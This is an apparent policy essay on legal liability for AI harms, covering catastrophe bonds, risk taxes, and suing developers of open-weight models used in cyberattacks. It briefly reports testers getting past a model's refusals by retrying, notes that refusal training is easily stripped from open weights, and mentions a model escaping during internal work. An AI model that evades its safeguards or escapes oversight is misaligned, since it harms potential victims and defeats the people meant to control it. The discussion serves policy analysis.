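Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average. Investors would also want a large reward for taking on a poorly understood risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. Part of the coupon would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. A developer with a poor score would pay more, as a company with a poor credit rating does when it borrows.

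Other people could also learn something about the risk from the price. Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds did not sell at a plausible price, a catastrophe might be more likely than developers or regulators had assumed. But this signal would be hard to interpret. A 12% coupon could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want another 10% for taking the risk, or that they expect to lose 4% and want another 8%. Investors might also refuse to buy because they didn't trust the trigger.

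The bond's price could not reflect the risk of extinction. Investors would lose everything in an extinction whether or not they had bought the bond, so they have no reason to ask for a higher coupon to cover that risk. They would want a higher coupon for smaller catastrophes, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also cause AI shares to fall. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies.

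The market would start small. Reti and Weil estimate that five large developers could each pay about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Even $500 million is 1% of the punitive damages in the $50 billion example. A developer with $100 million of bonds would save $4 million a year if a better safety score cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, far less than the $30 million cost of the precaution in the earlier examples. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At $5 billion, or $1 billion per developer, the same improvement would save each developer $40 million a year, enough to make the precaution worth taking.

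### A tax on risk

A government could instead charge the developer in the $50 billion example $1 billion every year, whether or not an accident happened. This would be a Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others. The tax would not require a warning shot, a lawsuit or a developer with $50 billion. It could also discourage a developer from risking extinction, because the developer would have to pay before any catastrophe happened. If the developer halved its risk and the government noticed, the tax would fall by $500 million a year.

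Weil supports taxes of this kind on carbon but doubts that one would work for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two models of the same size can pose very different risks, so a tax based on size would not reward the more careful developer. Weil also argues that a government able to measure a model's risk before release could simply decide whether to allow the release.

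Trout proposes that developers pay a fee for each large training run and that the government, in return, cover the losses from a disaster. The estimates would come from regularly surveying experts, including the developers, about how likely various disasters are. Respondents would also predict how the others will answer, and would earn more if their own answer proved more common than predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 10% of them will call a disaster likely, but 30% do, those 30% would earn a bonus, because their answer probably reflects something that many experts know privately. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as respondents expect most others to be honest.

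Developers would still want to understate the risk to reduce their fees, so Trout would have mostly independent respondents and could exclude a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Trout's sample question has a more basic weakness, because it is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Trout criticises the US government's fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's size. A fee based on the sample question would have much the same flaw, so the survey would also have to cover each developer's precautions.

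A tax could reflect what accidents reveal about risk without requiring one enormous payment. Suppose an accident led experts to raise their estimate of a developer's risk from 0.01% to 0.05% a year. The developer's tax would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion a year, and would fall again if it fixed the problem. The developer would still have a reason to hide the accident, though a weaker one than if it faced a $50 billion award.

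Trout's fee is due when a developer trains a model, so it would not apply to dangerous models trained before the law passed. A yearly charge for operating a model would also apply to those models, and would give the companies running them a reason to make them safer or shut them down.

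## Can liability reach developers of open-weight models?

A government can charge for running dangerous models only if it can find whoever runs them. This is hard with open-weight models because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, alter and run the models in private. The developer may never learn who has a copy.

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, and an American website hosts them. A small firm in Ohio retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and offers its version to security testers. A criminal in a third country downloads that version and uses it to break into an American hospital company, which had left a known software flaw unpatched for six months. The company loses $20 million, and delayed treatment injures some of its patients.

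| Who | Can victims identify them? | Can victims sue them? | Can victims collect? | Could they have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | If victims learn which model the criminal used | Perhaps | Mainly from assets in the United States | Yes, before publishing |
| Website | If victims learn where the file came from | Yes, but it has strong defences | Probably | Partly, until copies spread |
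| Ohio firm | If it put its name on its version | Yes | Only up to its assets and insurance | Partly, by leaving the refusals in place |
| Criminal | Rarely | In theory | Rarely | Yes |
| Hospital company | Yes | Patients can | Usually | Yes, by installing the patch |

The people who are easiest to sue are not always those who did most to cause the harm.

### Open models in this autumn's attacks

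In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open models with those of closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

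Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put the gap in hacking skills at 6 to 7 months in October. The two groups used different tests, so we can't tell from these figures whether the gap had widened since July. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

Open models are also cheap to use, and their safeguards are weak. A long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI compared, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

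On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It explained that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Because the resellers sell access to models, open weights may explain only part of the rise. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

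Artex, a framework that can turn any language model into a hacking tool, got the most attention. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, an account that reporters linked to the Chinese engineer Li Puhua published it in August. In October the developer denied responsibility for other people's crimes, and eventually removed the tool. In November the FBI warned that altered versions, archived copies and a commercial version were still spreading. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people offering Artex for download.

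Artex is a tool rather than a model, but published weights can spread in the same way. Artex also makes models harder to trace. A hospital that recognises Artex in its records may still not know which model the attacker connected to the tool, and therefore which developer to sue.

### A criminal between the developer and the victim

If the hospital company did identify the model and sued its developer for negligence, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts sometimes accept that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a supplier's carelessness and the victim's harm. They are less likely to accept this when the risk of that crime is what made the supplier's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who left customers' keys on the counter would struggle to avoid liability by blaming the burglar who used them.

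A developer whose own tests showed that its model could break into networks would have trouble arguing that such an attack was unforeseeable. But courts are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for what strangers do, and the RAND primer on AI and tort law predicts that states will differ in how they treat this kind of misuse.

Congress has removed this uncertainty for gun makers. A 2005 law protects them from most suits over crimes that others commit with their guns, and in 2025 the Supreme Court relied on it to reject Mexico's suit against American gun makers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar shield for AI developers that join a system of private oversight. These developers would be immune from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, but still liable for harm from their own use, such as a model that escapes during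 internal work. The shield would therefore allow a claim like Hugging Face's against OpenAI, but if it covered developers of open models, it would block the hospital company's. The paper also suggests a weaker version, a presumption against liability that victims could rebut with evidence.

The Ohio firm's changes give the developer another defence, that its model refused to help criminals when it was released. The firm could reply that it added no hacking skill, because the model already had it. A court might reasonably blame both. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, so a developer that relied on refusals alone should have expected somebody to remove them.

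### Suing and collecting abroad

An American court can hear a case against a foreign developer only if the developer has a sufficient connection to the place where victims sue. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's metal-cutting machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor but had not targeted New Jersey specifically, and the Supreme Court held that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over it. A developer that posts a model file for the whole world could argue that it targeted no state either. That argument would be weaker if the developer also sold access to the model to customers in the state where the hospital company sued.

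The developer might ignore the lawsuit. The hospital company could then win by default, but it would still have to collect the money. It could try to seize the developer's American bank accounts or payments from American customers. Otherwise it would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017, but no treaty requires Chinese courts to do so. They can also refuse to enforce the part of an award that far exceeds the actual loss, and such a refusal would block most of the punitive damages that Weil proposes for uncompensable catastrophes.

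These obstacles multiply. Suppose misuse of a published model does $100 million of expected harm. Victims can trace half of it to the model, courts hold the developer liable for 40% of that, and victims collect 90% of what courts award. The developer expects to pay

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × $100 million = $18 million.

If the developer is abroad and victims can collect only 10% of the $20 million in expected damages, it expects to pay $2 million, compared with $18 million for an American developer. If removing hacking material from the training data costs $5 million and halves the harm, it cuts the American developer's expected payments by $9 million and the foreign developer's by $1 million, so only the American developer would do it.

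A legislature could improve these odds by making foreign developers name a local representative and post a bond before selling anything in the country. This would work on a company that wants American customers, but not on a developer that is willing to give them up or that only publishes files.

The criminal is even harder to reach, and some attackers work for governments. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, reports that officials have tied Artex to breaches at the CIA and FBI. Foreign states are usually immune from lawsuits in American courts. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected an American's lawsuit accusing Ethiopia of infecting a home computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad.

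### Free software under the European directive

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), exempts non-commercial open-source software. This exemption would probably cover a university that publishes a model for other researchers. In principle, it would also cover a non-profit organisation.

Companies are a harder case. The directive treats supply as commercial if users pay for the software, or if they provide personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. It also covers products that a business supplies free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish weights for free and charge for access to their models. A court could see the free weights as a gift to the public or as advertising for the paid service, and the directive doesn't settle which.

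An open-weight model might also not count as open-source software. The directive describes such software as having openly shared source code that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. A model may not fit that description if its developer keeps the training code secret or forbids some uses.

A German company that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the model, although the original developer is not. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. A European firm in the Ohio firm's position could avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the model it had not changed.

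For products from outside Europe, victims can also claim against the importer, meaning whoever first supplies the product commercially in the EU, or against the manufacturer's authorised representative there. These rules work well for physical goods, which somebody has to ship. But when someone downloads weights directly from a foreign server, there may be no importer. If there is no representative either, liability can pass to a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch, a definition that hardly fits a download.

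A distributor can be liable if it fails to name a responsible business within a month of a victim's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would think the marketplace, or a trader it controls, was supplying the product. A website that shows each model under its developer's name would probably not be liable under this rule.

Even without the exemption, the hospital company could not claim under the directive, and an injured patient would have to show that the model was defective. A court would consider foreseeable use, including some misuse. But the directive's examples of misuse, by a distracted machine operator and by a child, are very different from a criminal removing a model's safeguards.

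The patient would have a better claim against the company that made the hospital's vulnerable software. A product can be defective because it is insecure, and a hacker's exploitation of the flaw does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer is also liable if it failed to supply a necessary security update. In the example, it had supplied an update that the hospital company had not installed, so the patient would probably have to sue the hospital company under national law.

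If nobody can be held liable, or those responsible are insolvent, the directive lets member countries compensate victims through a fund, preferably without public money. A levy on software companies could pay for such a fund, which would help patients whose attacker is never found.

### After the weights are out

If the Chinese developer published its model in 2026 and a new law in 2028 made developers strictly liable for misuse of open models, damages for the 2026 release might compensate some victims. But the law could not recall the copies or make them any safer. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently.

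The 2028 law could still influence later releases. A developer that wants to stay 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models has to publish a new model every few months, and each is likely to be more capable than the last. Even if the law came too late for the first dangerous model, it could prevent the release of a much more dangerous one.

How long an old model stays dangerous depends on how people use it and how well they defend against it. A new framework like Artex can make an older model more useful to criminals, while better security makes it less useful. Companies can fix many software flaws in days, but protecting people from a new pathogen takes much longer, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would stay dangerous for longer.

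### Websites and cloud companies

If the developer is out of reach, a legislature could make other companies in the supply chain liable. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, are an obvious choice because victims can find them and a court can order them to remove a file.

In the United States, a website that hosts model weights would probably defend itself with Section 230, which protects online platforms, although it is unclear whether the law covers such a site. The website could also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use their services like everyone else. European law protects hosts, but they can lose that protection if they know about illegal content and leave it up.

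A legislature could make websites liable for keeping a model online after a regulator warned them it was dangerous, without requiring them to test every upload. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a paper about companies that modify other developers' models, describes a milder option, in which governments encourage hosting sites to adopt voluntary guidance for those companies. It also suggests that policymakers clarify how tort law applies to the companies. Voluntary guidance costs little and is less likely to lead to overregulation, but a website that ignored it might face no penalty.

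Removing a file does not stop attackers who already have it, or who can get it from a foreign site or from each other. Removal may slow the spread of a large model more than that of a tool like Artex, because the weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, but it only takes one person to pass on a copy.

Cloud companies rent out the powerful computers that the largest open models need. They know who pays them and could check customers' identities and look for signs of an attack. Under current American law, a cloud company that treated a criminal like any other customer could make much the same argument as Twitter did. A statute could require cloud companies to make reasonable checks and let victims sue those that didn't.

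This would not cover attackers who use their own computers, stolen accounts or a cloud company in a country without such a law. State hackers can do all three. Ordinary criminals may also soon need the cloud less. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

### Local firms and hacked companies

Liability could influence the Ohio firm more easily than the Chinese developer. If the firm had to carry insurance, its insurer might require it to check customers' identities before giving them a model without refusals. The firm might decide that the business wasn't worth the premium. But a criminal with some technical skill could remove the refusals without the firm's help.

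Deployers of open models also have good reason to be careful. A bank that runs a free Chinese model usually has no supplier to reimburse it if the model deletes customers' records. Open-source licences normally disclaim all liability to users, although these disclaimers do not bind third parties harmed by the model. Holding the bank liable would encourage it to test the model and limit what the model can access. This would help prevent accidents at the bank but would not affect anyone who used the same model to attack it.

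When attackers exploit an unpatched system, the company running it could often have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Courts and regulators already make such companies pay. In 2017, attackers exploited a flaw in the systems of the credit agency Equifax about two months after a patch became available, and stole data on about 147 million people. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million.

A hacked company already bears its own losses, so liability matters because of the harm to others. Suppose the hospital company has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $20 million and cause $30 million in injuries to patients. Faster patching would prevent the attack and cost $600,000 a year. If the company isn't liable to patients, patching saves it an expected $400,000 a year, so it doesn't patch faster. Liability raises the expected saving to $1 million, so the company pays for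 the patching.

The NCSC's finding that nearly all the attacks were preventable makes this the most promising substitute in hacking cases. It also works whether the attacker is a criminal or a foreign government, and whether the model is open or closed. But it works only if a patch exists and the company has had time to install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were visible in Firefox's public code before the update reached users, so companies could not yet have installed it, and only the browser's maker could have shortened the delay.

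Liability for insecure computers also does nothing about harms that don't depend on them. If someone used a published model to help make a biological weapon, there would be no careless computer owner to sue.

### Careful releases or fewer releases?

Supporters of liability for open models point out that a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. The developer gets the publicity and the customers, while strangers bear much of the risk. A developer that expected to pay for misuse might test how easily people could remove the safeguards, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or offer the model through its own servers for a few months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

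The technology industry made the opposite case in a letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Microsoft, more than 270 companies and organisations have signed it, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic is not listed as a signatory. The signatories concede that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" once released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that open models increase competition, let customers control their own data and help defenders find flaws, and they warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

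Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent an American ban or limit on open models. The letter doesn't mention liability, but liability fits its request for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms" rather well, because a court awards damages only after someone has shown real harm. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has an opposing commercial interest.

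The attack on Hugging Face is the best example for people who argue in favor of open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

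Open developers have a better argument from economics than the one in the letter. In the earlier examples, strict liability worked because the firm received the whole benefit of its operation. A developer that gives a model away receives very little of the model's benefit. Suppose publishing a model is worth $300 million to the people who use it free and $20 million to the developer, and misuse does $100 million of harm. Society would gain $220 million from publication, but a strictly liable developer would lose $80 million, so it would keep the weights private. A university laboratory might stop publishing even if its expected liability were much lower.

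A negligence rule would be less harsh on careful developers, but courts would have to decide what reasonable care means when releasing a model can't be undone. Exempting non-commercial developers, as Europe does, would protect university research, but the exemption would apply no matter how dangerous a particular model is.

The warning about driving development overseas is partly out of date, since the open models that AISI and Epoch AI found best at hacking already come from China. American liability would do little to restrain their developers. Republican senators made a related argument against regulation at the September Senate hearing on rogue agents. Roll Call quotes Joni Ernst as saying, "What we don’t want to do is fall behind China."

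Foreign competition also affects how much harm an American release adds. Suppose an American company publishes a model that criminals use to do $5 million of harm a month, and a foreign developer would have published an equally capable one four months later. The American release adds about $20 million of harm, because criminals would have switched to the foreign model. If they keep using the American model for three years, and courts hold its developer liable for all the harm they do with it, the developer will owe $180 million. Liability that large could deter a release whose benefits exceed the harm it adds.

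Liability matters more if an American open-weight model is far ahead of anything criminals can already download. American companies make the leading closed models, and publishing the weights of one could give attackers months of progress in a day. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly does not cover open ones so far, so the threat of a lawsuit may be one of the few legal pressures on a company deciding whether to publish its weights.

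A negligence rule could separate these cases by how much a release added to what criminals could already do. A developer that published a model no better than existing open ones would face little risk of liability, while one that published a far more dangerous model would need to show that it had good reasons and had taken precautions. Comparisons like AISI's would give courts some evidence of that difference, at least for hacking.
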